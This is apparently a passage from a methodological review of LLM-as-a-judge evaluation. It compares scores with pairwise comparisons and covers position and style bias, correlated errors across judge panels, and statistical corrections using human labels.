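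These figures probably overstate the benefit of comparisons. The sample included 500 easy pairs in which one answer was deliberately bad, and these raise the comparisons' recovery. The scores and comparisons may also have come from different judges, because the separate scores resemble those in the main benchmark, which may have come from GPT-4.1 nano instead of GPT-5.

Anand tested whether different judges agree about which systems are better. Four judges compared the answers of 12 systems with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. They saw every pair in both orders and repeated each comparison. The main result is a reliability ceiling:

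ceiling = variance between systems ÷ (variance between systems + variance from judges disagreeing about systems)

The reliability of a single judge approaches this ceiling as the number of test prompts grows. The ceiling for comparisons was 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. Anand contrasts this with ceilings of 0.600 to 0.798 for scores from 0 to 5, but that range leaves out some of the paper's better results for scores. With six current judges, the ceilings for scores ranged from 0.798 to 0.929 across four sets of prompts. When the comparisons excluded the oldest systems, the lower end of one interval fell to 0.824, so the advantage of comparisons over scores from current judges is uncertain on some prompts.

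Better scoring instructions also helped. On MT-Bench, replacing a general 0-to-5 rubric with the benchmark's own template raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. The template uses a ten-point scale and includes some reference answers.

A high ceiling shows that the judges agree with one another about the systems, but they could still share a bias. The ceiling also describes win rates averaged over many prompts. Comparing a single idea once with a fixed baseline only shows whether it is better or worse, so all the ideas that beat the baseline are tied.

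### When comparisons did worse

Landesberg also ran a stricter test, in which the judge had to choose the best of four answers. Scoring took four queries per prompt, and comparing every pair once took six:

| Judge | Prompts | Recovery, four scores | Recovery, six comparisons | Recovery, four comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26.2% | 12.3% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 79.8% | 68.6% | 73.2% |

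The six comparisons used more than twice as many tokens as the four scores and still did worse with both judges. The four-comparison version matched the scores only in number of queries, although the paper describes it as matching them in tokens. At the average length of a comparison, four comparisons would have used 37% to 60% more tokens than the four scores.

The samples are too small to show that comparisons are worse. If recovery varies between prompts as much as it does in the main benchmark, the 95% margin of error is about 16 percentage points with 100 prompts and 25 with 40. The judges also received each pair in only one order, so position bias may have changed some verdicts. But the test shows no sign of the large gain that the results on the 7,000 pairs suggested.

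### The order of the two candidates

Position bias can be large. In Anand's test, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when the same answer came second. The effect varied between systems and reached 25 points. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so always listing a new system first could produce an apparent improvement of that size. Only 15.9% of the papers in Anand's audit controlled the order. In *Active Learners as Efficient PRP Rerankers*, Figueiredo Paschmann, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) found that swapping the order of two documents reversed the judge's preference in 20.6% of 1.2 million pairs.

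The group can ask about each pair in both orders, or ask once in a random order. Suppose A wins with probability p + b when it comes first and p − b when it comes second. Both approaches give A an average win rate of p, but with two queries about the same pair the variances differ:

- one query in each order: (p(1 − p) − b²) ÷ 2
- two queries in random orders: p(1 − p) ÷ 2

An advantage of 8.6 points means b is 0.043, and the two variances differ by less than 1% for an evenly matched pair. A random order is therefore almost as good as using both orders, and the group can use the second query on another pair. Using both orders is worthwhile when the bias is strong. If p is 0.6 and b is 0.3, it reduces the variance by more than a third.

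### Verdicts that run in circles

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had LLM judges compare three models' answers to the same instruction and counted how often a judge preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, this happened on 4.0% to 8.5% of the instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. With the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, it happened on 21% to 23%.

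Ordinary errors could produce rates like these. If the answers have a true order and each verdict matches it with probability p, independently of the others, then

chance of a circle = p²(1 − p) + p(1 − p)² = p(1 − p)

Coin tosses would give 25%, so GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate is not far from guessing. A judge would match GPT-4 Turbo's rate if 4% to 9% of its verdicts were wrong. Most of these errors were probably stable, since Xu and colleagues set the temperature to zero and averaged two queries in each order. They found that position bias caused some, but not all, of the circles.

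The circles disappeared when they averaged GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions and compared whole models. But the ranking of 20 models still depended on which one was the fixed baseline. Comparing every model with every other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's leaderboard from 0.950 to 0.964. They also propose adding a new model with fewer comparisons by matching it with opponents of similar estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 100 models, the new model would need about seven opponents.

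### Choosing among conference papers

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compared the formats on a task close to the research group's. GPT-4o mini, now an old model, read the titles and abstracts of 232 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The reference label was the average of the human reviewers' scores. Top-20 precision is the share of the model's 20 highest-ranked papers that reviewers had scored at 6 or above. Choosing at random would give about 40%.

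| Method | Queries per paper | Rank correlation with reviewers | Top-20 precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.42 | 61% |
| Average of five scores | 5 | 0.48 | Not reported |
| Elo, random pairs | 5 | 0.41 | 55% |
| Swiss tournament, eight rounds | 4 | 0.08 | 30% |

A single score did about as well as Elo while using a fifth of the queries, and the average of five scores correlated better with the reviewers than Elo did with the same number of queries. Elo's disadvantage may come partly from how it uses the verdicts, since Huang and Zhou note that a Bradley–Terry fit would be a stronger method.

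An appendix to the paper gives single scores a top-20 precision of zero, but only because of how the software broke ties. The judge gave its highest score to 87 of the 232 papers, and the software took the first 20 of those in its list. The papers were probably in order of their human scores, lowest first. Drawing 20 of the 87 at random gives an average precision of 61%, the figure in the table above. The difference from Elo's 55% is about one paper in 20, too small to mean much. Groups that use whole-number scores should break ties at random or with more queries, because file order may be related to quality.

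Huang and Zhou then ranked all 11,513 submissions with scores. The average of three scores per paper had a correlation of 0.20 with the reviewers, while Elo reached only 0.14 with four times as many queries. In this larger test, Swiss and Elo were about equally good at separating papers above and below the acceptance line, so the very low Swiss correlation on the 232 papers may have been due to chance. Neither scores nor Elo did well with two open-weight models on the 232 papers, where the best correlation for either format was 0.19.

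Scoring several papers in one query may be a useful compromise. The judge read five abstracts together and scored each one. Averaging three such passes, with new random groups each time, gave a correlation of 0.39 and took about 0.6 queries per paper. This format also had the highest correlation with later citations (0.38, versus 0.31 for Elo and 0.24 for single scores), though only 126 papers had usable citation data. Papers near the start of the prompt got higher scores, so the order should be random here too.

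### Reranking documents with a limited number of queries

Search systems often have to find the ten most relevant of 100 documents within a few hundred queries. Figueiredo Paschmann and colleagues compared sorting algorithms with a method that concentrates on the candidates for the top ten. It splits the 100 documents into ten groups and runs a knockout tournament in each. It then ranks the best of the ten group winners first, finds a new winner among the remaining documents in that group, and repeats the process until it has filled all ten places.

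The judge was Flan-T5-XL, a small model from 2022. Each ranking gets a score from 0 to 100, which is higher when the most relevant documents are nearer the top. The original list, from a keyword search, scored 49.3.

| Method | Both orders, 100 queries | 300 | 500 | Random order, 100 queries | 300 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quicksort | 55.9 | 56.2 | 56.7 | 54.5 | 57.6 | 63.8 |
| Bubble sort | 49.3 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 55.9 | 62.0 | 65.4 |
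| Heap sort | 6.8 | 23.0 | 68.2 | 6.6 | 68.5 | 68.7 |
| Group knockouts | 30.1 | 66.1 | 67.0 | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.0 |

With 300 queries and each pair judged in both orders, the group knockouts scored 66.1, almost ten points more than the best sorting algorithm. With 100 queries, they had not finished their first matches and scored lower than the original list. Heap sort narrowly had the best result with 500 queries, but stopping it early gave a far worse list than not reranking at all, so it is the riskiest choice under a tight limit. The query limit therefore matters as much as the choice of method. With the same number of queries, judging each pair in one random order usually gave a better result than judging it in both orders, because it covered twice as many pairs.

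When every method ran to completion on seven search tasks, the group knockouts needed 232 queries in random order and scored 56.8 on average. Bubble sort scored 60.4 but needed 941 queries, with both orders. On one task, Touché, keyword search alone scored 44.2 and every method made the list worse, with heap sort scoring 28.4. A complete sort therefore does not help when the judge ranks the results less accurately than the original order does.

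The study did not test scoring, so its results show how to schedule comparisons but not whether to use them instead of scores. With the same 300 queries, the judge could have scored every document three times.

### Rating first and comparing near the cut

A mixed design uses scores to find the contenders and comparisons to choose among them. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, studied this for human evaluators who give either a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one item or a preference between two. In their model, both answers depend on the same hidden quality:

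chance of a thumbs-up for i = Φ(β₀ × (quality of i − threshold))

chance that i beats j = Φ(β₁ × (quality of i − quality of j))

Here β₀ and β₁ set how accurate each kind of answer is. The simulations used values that make ratings right 75% of the time and comparisons between random items right 85% of the time.

Early on, a random comparison is often wasted because it may only show which of two poor items is worse, while a rating gives a rough idea of where an item stands. Ratings are much less useful near the cutoff. In a typical pool of 40 items, the model gives the second-best item a thumbs-up 96% of the time and the third-best 93% of the time. By the sample-size formulas, telling them apart with a 5% error rate would take more than 800 ratings but only about 40 direct comparisons.

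The proposed method estimates how much quality the group could lose by putting an item on the wrong side of the cut. It then picks the rating or comparison that should reduce this expected loss most per unit of cost. Near the end of the budget, it instead picks whichever is most likely to improve the final selection immediately. Goldberger and Rudi simulated pools of 10 to 160 items with a budget of four ratings per item. In a typical case, the method used most of the first half of the budget on ratings, then gradually moved to comparisons between items close to the cut.

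Using only ratings lost 1.34 to 15.9 times as much quality as the mixed method. Using only comparisons was about as good as the mixed method when a comparison used twice as much of the budget as a rating. When a comparison used three times as much, the loss grew by 57% to 167% with comparisons alone and by 43% to 88% with the mixed method. A simpler plan that splits the budget evenly between ratings and comparisons was worse than the full mixed method in 22 of 24 cases, by up to 29%.

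An LLM judge differs from these simulated evaluators in two ways. Its comparisons cost only about 1.4 times as much as its scores, which favours comparisons. But a score from 1 to 10 carries more information than a thumbs-up, particularly among the best items, so scores alone should do much better than they did in the study. The study supports comparing only contenders, but its results don't show how to split an LLM judge's budget between scores and comparisons.

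### Which format is better for the same money?

A simple calculation shows how much more accurate comparisons have to be. Suppose the judge's impression of each candidate has a standard deviation of s, whether it scores the candidate alone or compares it with another, and it always prefers the one with the better impression. For close candidates, the number of queries that comparisons need for the same accuracy, relative to scores, is

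(π ÷ 2) × (1 − 1/N)

where N is the number of candidates and every candidate gets the same number of queries. This is 0.79 for two candidates, 1.05 for three and 1.49 for 20. Comparing just two candidates saves queries because each verdict uses both impressions. In a larger group, a score helps to place a candidate against all its rivals, while a verdict compares it with only one and hides how large the difference was.

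If a comparison costs 1.4 times as much as a score, comparing 20 finalists costs about 2.1 times as much as scoring them to the same accuracy. Comparisons are worth the extra cost only if showing the judge two candidates together makes its impression of each about 30% less noisy, or reduces bias that differs between candidates.

Scores are therefore the better default for a large pool, especially when the budget allows only a few queries per candidate. They are also easier to reuse. If the research group adds 50 ideas next month, it can score them with the same judge and instructions, whereas with comparisons it would have to match the new ideas against old ones.

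Comparisons make more sense for a few finalists that repeated scoring cannot separate. If the judge gives two ideas an 8 every time, a hundred more scores will not break the tie, but one comparison might. Comparisons can also help when the judge uses only a few values on its scale, as in Landesberg's main benchmark. If the interface returns token probabilities, the group can first try an expected score, which may break the tie without a comparison.

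The group can test which format works better for its own judge on a sample of close pairs whose better idea it already knows. If a comparison costs 1.5 times as much as a score, four comparisons cost the same as six scores, three for each idea. The group should count how often each format picks the better idea, with the comparisons in random order and ties counted as half. If neither format is clearly ahead, it can score all 200 ideas and use comparisons only for those still tied around tenth place.

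## Which errors remain however often the judge is asked?

More queries bring the group closer to the judge's long-run verdict on each idea, but that verdict can be wrong. Some judges, for instance, consistently favor elaborate writing. In *Ask the Right Comparison*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o mini pairs of answers with the same content, one plain and one with added authoritative-sounding phrases. It chose the elaborate answer every time. It also marked down answers padded with obvious filler, so it seems to reward the appearance of substance more than length.

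Suppose answer A is better than answer B but plainer. On the Bradley–Terry scale, A's lead in quality is worth 0.5, and B's elaborate style is worth 1.0 to this judge. Without the preference for style, A would win 62% of their comparisons. With it, B wins 62%, and repeats make the wrong result look more certain:

| Comparisons of A and B | Chance that the majority favours B | Typical 95% interval for B's win rate |
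|---|---|---|
| 11 | 80% | 34% to 91% |
| 101 | 99% | 53% to 72% |
| 1,001 | almost 100% | 59% to 65% |

After 11 comparisons, the interval still includes 50%, so a careful group would treat the contest as undecided. After 101, the group would confidently choose the worse answer. The interval measures how precisely the group knows the judge's preference, not whether that preference is right.

### A top five that more comparisons did not correct

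The main test used 15 judges and the same sets of 30 answers as the earlier experiment on choosing comparisons. Each answer was a short overview of the Moon made up of six statements, each either true or false, and the five best answers were entirely correct. Half of the overviews, chosen independently of quality, had an empty but impressive-sounding clause after each statement.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues first ranked the overviews by their wins alone, then with a correction for elaborate style. Five of the judges had a clear bias, and these are their results after all 870 comparisons:

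| Judge | Recall of the top five, wins alone | Recall with the correction | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

With the Llama judge, ranking by wins reached a recall of 0.50 after 120 comparisons, and the remaining 750 did not improve it. With more comparisons, this kind of ranking approaches the order given by true quality plus the judge's bonus for style, so an elaborate overview ranks above a better plain one whenever the bonus is larger than the difference in quality. Showing each pair in both orders and taking the majority didn't help either, because it corrects only for the effect of position.

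Only Llama and Qwen had enough sets of overviews to be tested separately, and both gains were statistically significant. The other three gains are less certain because each comes from only three to five sets.

Seven stronger judges, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, found all five of the best overviews without any correction, so the correction could not improve their results. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly worse with it, falling from 0.93 to 0.87. The strong judges' success is weak evidence that such judges are unbiased in general. Some of them judged only one or two sets, and a model that knows the basic facts about the Moon can look for false statements. Research ideas rarely contain such clear errors, so style may affect a strong judge's rankings of them more.

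### Why comparisons cannot separate quality from style

The correction adds a term to the Bradley–Terry model. Let q be an answer's quality, and let x be 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is plain. Then

log-odds that i beats j = (q_i − q_j) + c × (x_i − x_j) + position effect

where c is the judge's bonus for elaborate style. The first version of the paper presented this model as the solution, with a sketch of a proof that the right mix of comparisons would reveal both q and c. The revised version, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, proves that no mix can. The proof takes three lines:

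1. Pick any number d. Replace every q_i with q_i + d × x_i, and replace c with c − d.
2. The first term of the log-odds rises by d × (x_i − x_j) and the second falls by the same amount, so the total does not change.
3. Both sets of values therefore predict every verdict equally well, and no amount of data can favour one over the other.

In the example above, the judge would give the same verdicts if B were truly better by 0.5 and style earned no bonus, so asking again can't show which is true. The group can isolate the position effect by showing the same answer first in one query and second in the next, but it can't vary style this way because each answer has only one.

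The correction still raised recall because the software used a prior, an assumption about which values of q and c were plausible. This prior favoured explaining the verdicts with one bonus for style over explaining them with 30 separate differences in quality, so the software in effect treated any average advantage of elaborate answers as bias. That was right for the Moon overviews, since the researchers had assigned style independently of quality. A simpler method, which removes the part of each answer's estimated quality that length predicts, worked equally well.

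The same correction does harm when better answers really are longer. On SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, it lowered recall from 0.52 to 0.43. On Nectar, where GPT-4 had ranked seven answers to each prompt, recall of the top two fell from 0.58 to 0.52. In simulations, the correction stopped helping once the correlation between quality and style passed a threshold of 0.22 to 0.60, depending mainly on the number of answers and the size of the bias. The revised paper concludes that debiasing from comparisons alone relies on an assumption set by the prior rather than on estimation.

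If the research group's judge favours detailed proposals, the group can't tell from the verdicts whether detail is a sign of better ideas. Trusted human labels can help settle this, and so can changing what the judge compares.

### Writing the same answer in two styles

The revised paper's remedy is to write each answer twice with the same content, once plainly and once elaborately. The two versions have the same quality, so q cancels when the judge compares them, leaving only the style bonus and the position effect.

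Suppose the elaborate version wins 85% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second, which gives log-odds of 1.73 and 0.41. The style bonus c is their average, 1.07, and the position effect is half their difference, 0.66. The three-line proof no longer applies, because replacing q with q + d × x would give two different qualities to the same content.

Xu, Zeng and colleagues tested this with four open-weight judges and between 8 and 40 pieces of content, each in both styles. They measured how much better the best value of c fitted the verdicts than other values up to one unit away. When the model treated the two versions as unrelated answers, the difference was zero with both 240 and 6,320 comparisons. When the model gave both versions the same quality, the difference grew from 10.8 to 172.7 nats, a unit of log-likelihood. A difference of 10.8 nats means the best value made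 the observed verdicts about 49,000 times as probable as the worst one did.

The research group could apply this to pointwise scores by having a model write a short and a long version of each of 20 proposals. The average difference between the two scores would show how much the judge rewards length. The group could instead have a model rewrite all 200 proposals to the same length and format, so that the bonus is the same for every idea. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices, rewriting 200 proposals of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $10, not counting any reasoning tokens.

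Both approaches work only if rewriting leaves the content unchanged. If the short version loses a useful detail, part of the difference in score is a real difference in quality. Neither approach works for biases about the content itself, such as a preference for fashionable topics, because a proposal on a different topic is a different idea.

### What more test prompts do not fix

When the candidates are whole systems, averaging over many prompts removes much of a judge's error, but a judge can also have a lasting preference for one system. Anand measures how much this matters by dividing the error in a comparison of systems into four parts:

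error variance = A ÷ prompts + B ÷ judges + C ÷ (prompts × judges) + D ÷ (prompts × judges × repeats)

- A is large when systems do well on different prompts.
- B is large when judges disagree about which systems are better overall.
- C is large when judges disagree about how a system did on particular prompts.
- D is the sampling variance.

Repeating a query reduces only D. Adding prompts reduces A, C and D, but not B. With one judge, the error variance therefore approaches B as the number of prompts grows. A judge that is equally strict with every system adds nothing to B.

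B therefore sets the ceiling on a single judge's reliability, which is the variance between systems divided by the sum of that variance and B. For the MT-Bench prompts, the ceiling was 0.600 when Anand used all nine judges to estimate B and 0.798 with the six current ones. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a second copy of one of the six from a different provider. Neither ceiling reaches 0.8, a conventional standard for reliability. The ceilings imply that B is 0.67 times the variance between systems for the nine judges and 0.25 times for the six, so with unlimited prompts the averages of several judges would have these reliabilities:

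| Judges averaged | Drawn from judges like the nine | Drawn from judges like the six |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

With only 30 prompts, A adds more error, and reaching 0.8 takes 25 judges like the nine or five like the six.

Ignoring B also makes confidence intervals too narrow. Resampling the prompts, a common way to calculate these intervals, made them too narrow by a factor of 1.3 to 2.8 when there was only one judge. Anand found that, for a fixed number of calls, running each judge once on each prompt was always best. On MT-Bench, the lowest error came from 30 prompts and four judges with 120 calls, and from 108 prompts and ten judges with 1,080 calls.

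Several judges need not take more calls than one. Zhu and colleagues rotate five judges across a system's answers, so each answer gets one score and every judge scores the system equally often. They tested this on MT-Bench with five models and five judge calls per prompt, and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice:

| How the five calls were used | Wrong top model |
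|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% |
| A randomly chosen judge for each answer | 33% |
| All five judges on one answer | 27% |
| Five answers, with the judges in rotation | 20% |

Rotation did better than using all five judges on one answer because it covered more answers. But the comparison counts only judge calls, and writing five answers instead of one could cost more than the judging. The test also defines "wrong" as different from the panel, so it cannot detect a bias that all five judges share.

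Each of the group's 200 ideas needs a score from every judge on the panel, since some judges are more generous than others. Rotating through the judges with one query per idea would favor the ideas scored by the more generous judges.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

Adding judges helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose the errors of k judges each have a variance of v, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The sum of the errors has k variances and k × (k − 1) covariances, so the variance of their average is

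v × (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

The average of n independent judges would have a variance of v ÷ n. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Nine judges count as nine independent votes when r is 0, and as one vote when r is 1. For any r above 0, adding judges cannot raise the number of independent votes above 1/r.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured r, the average correlation between two judges' errors, for nine models from seven companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, MNLI, a judge decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label was the majority answer of 100 people. Across 1,000 questions, r was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation,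 five judges would be worth 1.95 votes and a hundred 2.52.

The panel's majority vote was hardly more accurate than its best member on MNLI and less accurate on three other tasks:

| Task | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Prediction if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (the same task with other sentences) | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing the likelier explanation) | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
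| RewardBench (choosing the better answer) | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI questions, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped. The average correlation was 0.39 between judges from different companies and 0.44 between those from the same one. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different companies and had a correlation of 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the panel to the equivalent of 1.94 independent votes. Two established ways of weighting the votes, one of which used the correct answers to set the weights, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

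The comparison with the best judge slightly understates the panel's value, because people without labels don't know which judge is best. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the majority vote was 4.5 percentage points better than a judge picked at random. Some of the shared errors may also come from the labels. The 100 people were divided on many of the questions, and where their majority was narrow, nine judges that all gave the other answer counted as nine errors. But even on questions where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was worth only 2.67 votes.

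The same formula applies to repeats, since asking one judge 25 times is like using a panel of 25 copies. The correlation between the errors of two repeats is

r = variance of the bias ÷ (variance of the bias + sampling variance)

If the bias varies between ideas with a standard deviation of 0.8 points and the sampling noise has a standard deviation of 0.6, r is 0.64. Twenty-five repeats are then worth 1.53 independent votes, and further repeats cannot raise that above 1.56.

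### Giving better judges more weight

A panel often mixes good and poor judges, so it seems natural to weight them. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, do this by adding a sensitivity, g, for each judge to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that judge k prefers i to j = g_k × (strength of i − strength of j)

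A judge with a high g responds even to small differences, while one with a g near zero picks almost at random, so its verdicts have little effect on the ranking. The software estimates the sensitivities and strengths together, without any reference labels. This raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.970 to 0.996 for 20 models from Chatbot Arena. In simulations where judges differed in sensitivity, the ordinary model's 95% intervals contained the true strengths less and less often as comparisons accumulated, because the intervals shrank around biased estimates.

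*Who can we trust?* (2026) makes a similar change for judges that return probabilities. The method estimates a reliability for each judge, because averaging the probabilities before fitting the model treats every judge as equally reliable.

Spreading a small number of comparisons over more judges can make the resulting ranking less accurate. Xu, Tan and colleagues found this when they had 18 judges compare 45 models and tried to recover the full ranking from a sample of the verdicts. With many comparisons, more judges made the ranking more accurate. They explain that when comparisons are few, each judge in a large panel gives too few verdicts for its reliability to be estimated. The evidence that more judges can reduce accuracy is limited, because they repeated each setting only five times, and a correlation improved with more judges when it was based on the models' estimated strengths instead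 of their ranks. A plain average has no judge weights to estimate, so it avoids this problem, but a weak judge can still make it less accurate.

These weights measure how closely a judge follows the panel's common ranking, which may be wrong. If four out of five judges reward elaborate style, the model will probably give the fifth too little weight. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example with three answers to a coding question. Answer A is correct but terse, B is polished but has a fatal bug, and C is incomplete. A judge with coding expertise prefers A to B 62% of the time, while two general judges each prefer A only 15% of the time. When their judgments are pooled, A beats B in 31% of comparisons, and collecting more comparisons only makes B's lead more certain.

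A single sensitivity per judge cannot describe this case, because the expert follows the consensus on C but reverses it on A and B. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second part to each judge's scores:

judge's score = sensitivity × consensus score + the judge's own pattern of preferences

The fitted model then shows that one judge ranks A first, which pooling would have hidden. But its consensus still puts B first, and the group needs outside knowledge to recognize that it should trust the coding expert.

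### Agreement between judges and agreement with people

Anand finds that a second judge can help more than any number of extra prompts, while Kohli finds that nine judges are barely better than one. These results are compatible because Anand measures whether another set of judges would give the same ranking, and Kohli measures whether the panel gives the same answers as people.

Adding judges averages out the biases that differ between them, but the bias they share remains. A measure of reproducibility counts this shared bias as a real difference between candidates.

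Suppose the true quality of the 200 ideas has a standard deviation of 1 point, the shared bias 0.5, each judge's own bias 0.5 and the sampling noise 0.8, all independent of one another. Reliability is then the correlation between the scores of two separate panels, and recovery is the correlation between a panel's scores and true quality:

| Plan | Queries per idea | Reliability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
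| One judge, once | 1 | 0.58 | 68% |
| One judge, 25 times | 25 | 0.82 | 81% |
| Five judges, once each | 5 | 0.88 | 84% |
| Five judges, five times each | 25 | 0.94 | 87% |
| Unlimited judges | Unlimited | 1.00 | 89% |

Under these assumptions, one query to each of five judges works better than 25 queries to one judge. But even when any two panels would choose the same ten ideas, recovery stops at 89%. If the shared bias were as large as the differences in true quality, recovery would stop at 71%.

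Anand's SummEval results show a similar gap. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but agreement with three human experts on the order of the 16 systems (Kendall's rank correlation) rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. Neither more judges nor more articles improved recall of the experts' top three, which stayed between 23% and 32% in every configuration, against 18.8% for a random choice. Some of the misses may come from noise in the experts' labels, since the experts disagreed about the systems more than the LLM judges did.

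## How much human checking does a trustworthy selection need?

More judges and more queries leave the judges' shared bias in place, but human labels can correct it without anyone labelling everything. Suppose a company wants the better of two chatbots, A and B, each of which has answered 1,000 questions. A judge scores all 2,000 answers from 1 to 10, and people score a random 100 answers from each chatbot:

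| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's average, all 1,000 answers | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Average of human score minus judge's score, 100 labelled answers | +0.5 | −0.4 |
| Corrected average | 7.7 | 7.2 |

The judge ranks B first, and the correction reverses the order. The rule is

corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled answers

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. The company uses the random labels to estimate the judge's average bias for each chatbot, so it doesn't need to know which features of an answer bias the judge's scores. If the differences between human and judge scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, 100 labels give their average a standard error of 0.15. A's corrected lead of 0.5 points then has a standard error of about 0.22. The company can reduce that error by collecting more labels, but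 more judge queries would barely change it.

Developers often use human labels only to check that a judge is good enough. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) points out that they then discard the labels, and proposes using them as the main measurement, with the judge's scores as a supplement.

The correction does not work this way for the research group's 200 ideas, because each idea is a single item. Reading 20 random ideas would show how much the judge overrates ideas on average, but subtracting that amount from all 200 scores would leave the order unchanged. Labels on some ideas can help correct the scores of others only if the bias varies with something measurable, such as length. Otherwise, people have to read the ideas whose place is in doubt.

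### A correction that cannot change the order

When the judge only says whether an answer is right or wrong, there is an older alternative from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of right answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

true accuracy = (share the judge accepts + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This misclassification correction can't change which candidate comes first if the group measures the two error rates once and reuses them for every candidate. Reusing the rates seems to save human checking, but it makes the formula the same rising straight line for every candidate. The correction then only divides the gap between candidates by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which makes a wrong gap look larger.

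Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions with known answers. Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate:

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Misclassification, shared error rates | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
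| Misclassification, separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Dividing −12.7 by 0.38 gives the −33. Only the prediction-powered correction put Gemma clearly ahead, and it overstated the lead so much that its interval excluded the true value.

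*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, the prediction-powered correction has a smaller variance than the misclassification correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. In its simulations with a sensitivity and specificity of 60%, the misclassification correction's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best prediction-powered version. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that a corrected judge can be more precise than human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. For ranking, the prediction-powered correction with separate labels for each candidate is the safer choice.

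### Labels picked because the judge looked unsure

Labeling answers at random seems wasteful when the judge is obviously right about most of them. A group can instead have people label the doubtful cases, but it must then account for how it chose those cases.

Suppose the judge has high confidence in its scores for 800 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers and low confidence in the other 200. Its scores match human scores on average in the first group and are one point too high in the second, so it overrates the answers by 0.2 points on average. If people label 10% of the first group and 60% of the second, the human score minus the judge's score averages 0 over the 80 labels from the first group and −1 over the 120 from the second. The plain average of all 200 differences is −0.6, three times the size of the true error, and collecting more labels in the same proportions would not correct it.

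The remedy is to divide each difference by the chance that the group had of labelling that case:

average difference = sum of (difference ÷ chance of being labelled) ÷ number of answers

The 120 unsure cases contribute −1 ÷ 0.6 each, which sums to −200, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct −0.2. For the method to work, every answer must have a known, nonzero chance of being labelled, including those where the judge looks certain. Very small chances are risky, since a case with a 1% chance of being labelled counts a hundred times if drawn.

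With these weights, the correction stays valid even if the judge is poor, because its validity depends on the random choice of cases, not on the judge's accuracy. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) tested a related method with judges that were all biased upwards, judges whose errors had a correlation of 0.82, and judges that all failed on the same 8% of cases. The method's error guarantee held each time, but it needed more labels when the judge was worse.

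### Finding the best system with selective audits

In *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence*, Ao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used these ideas in a procedure for finding the best of several systems. They introduced it in January and extended it in March. In their example, a judge query costs one cent and a human audit costs 20 cents.

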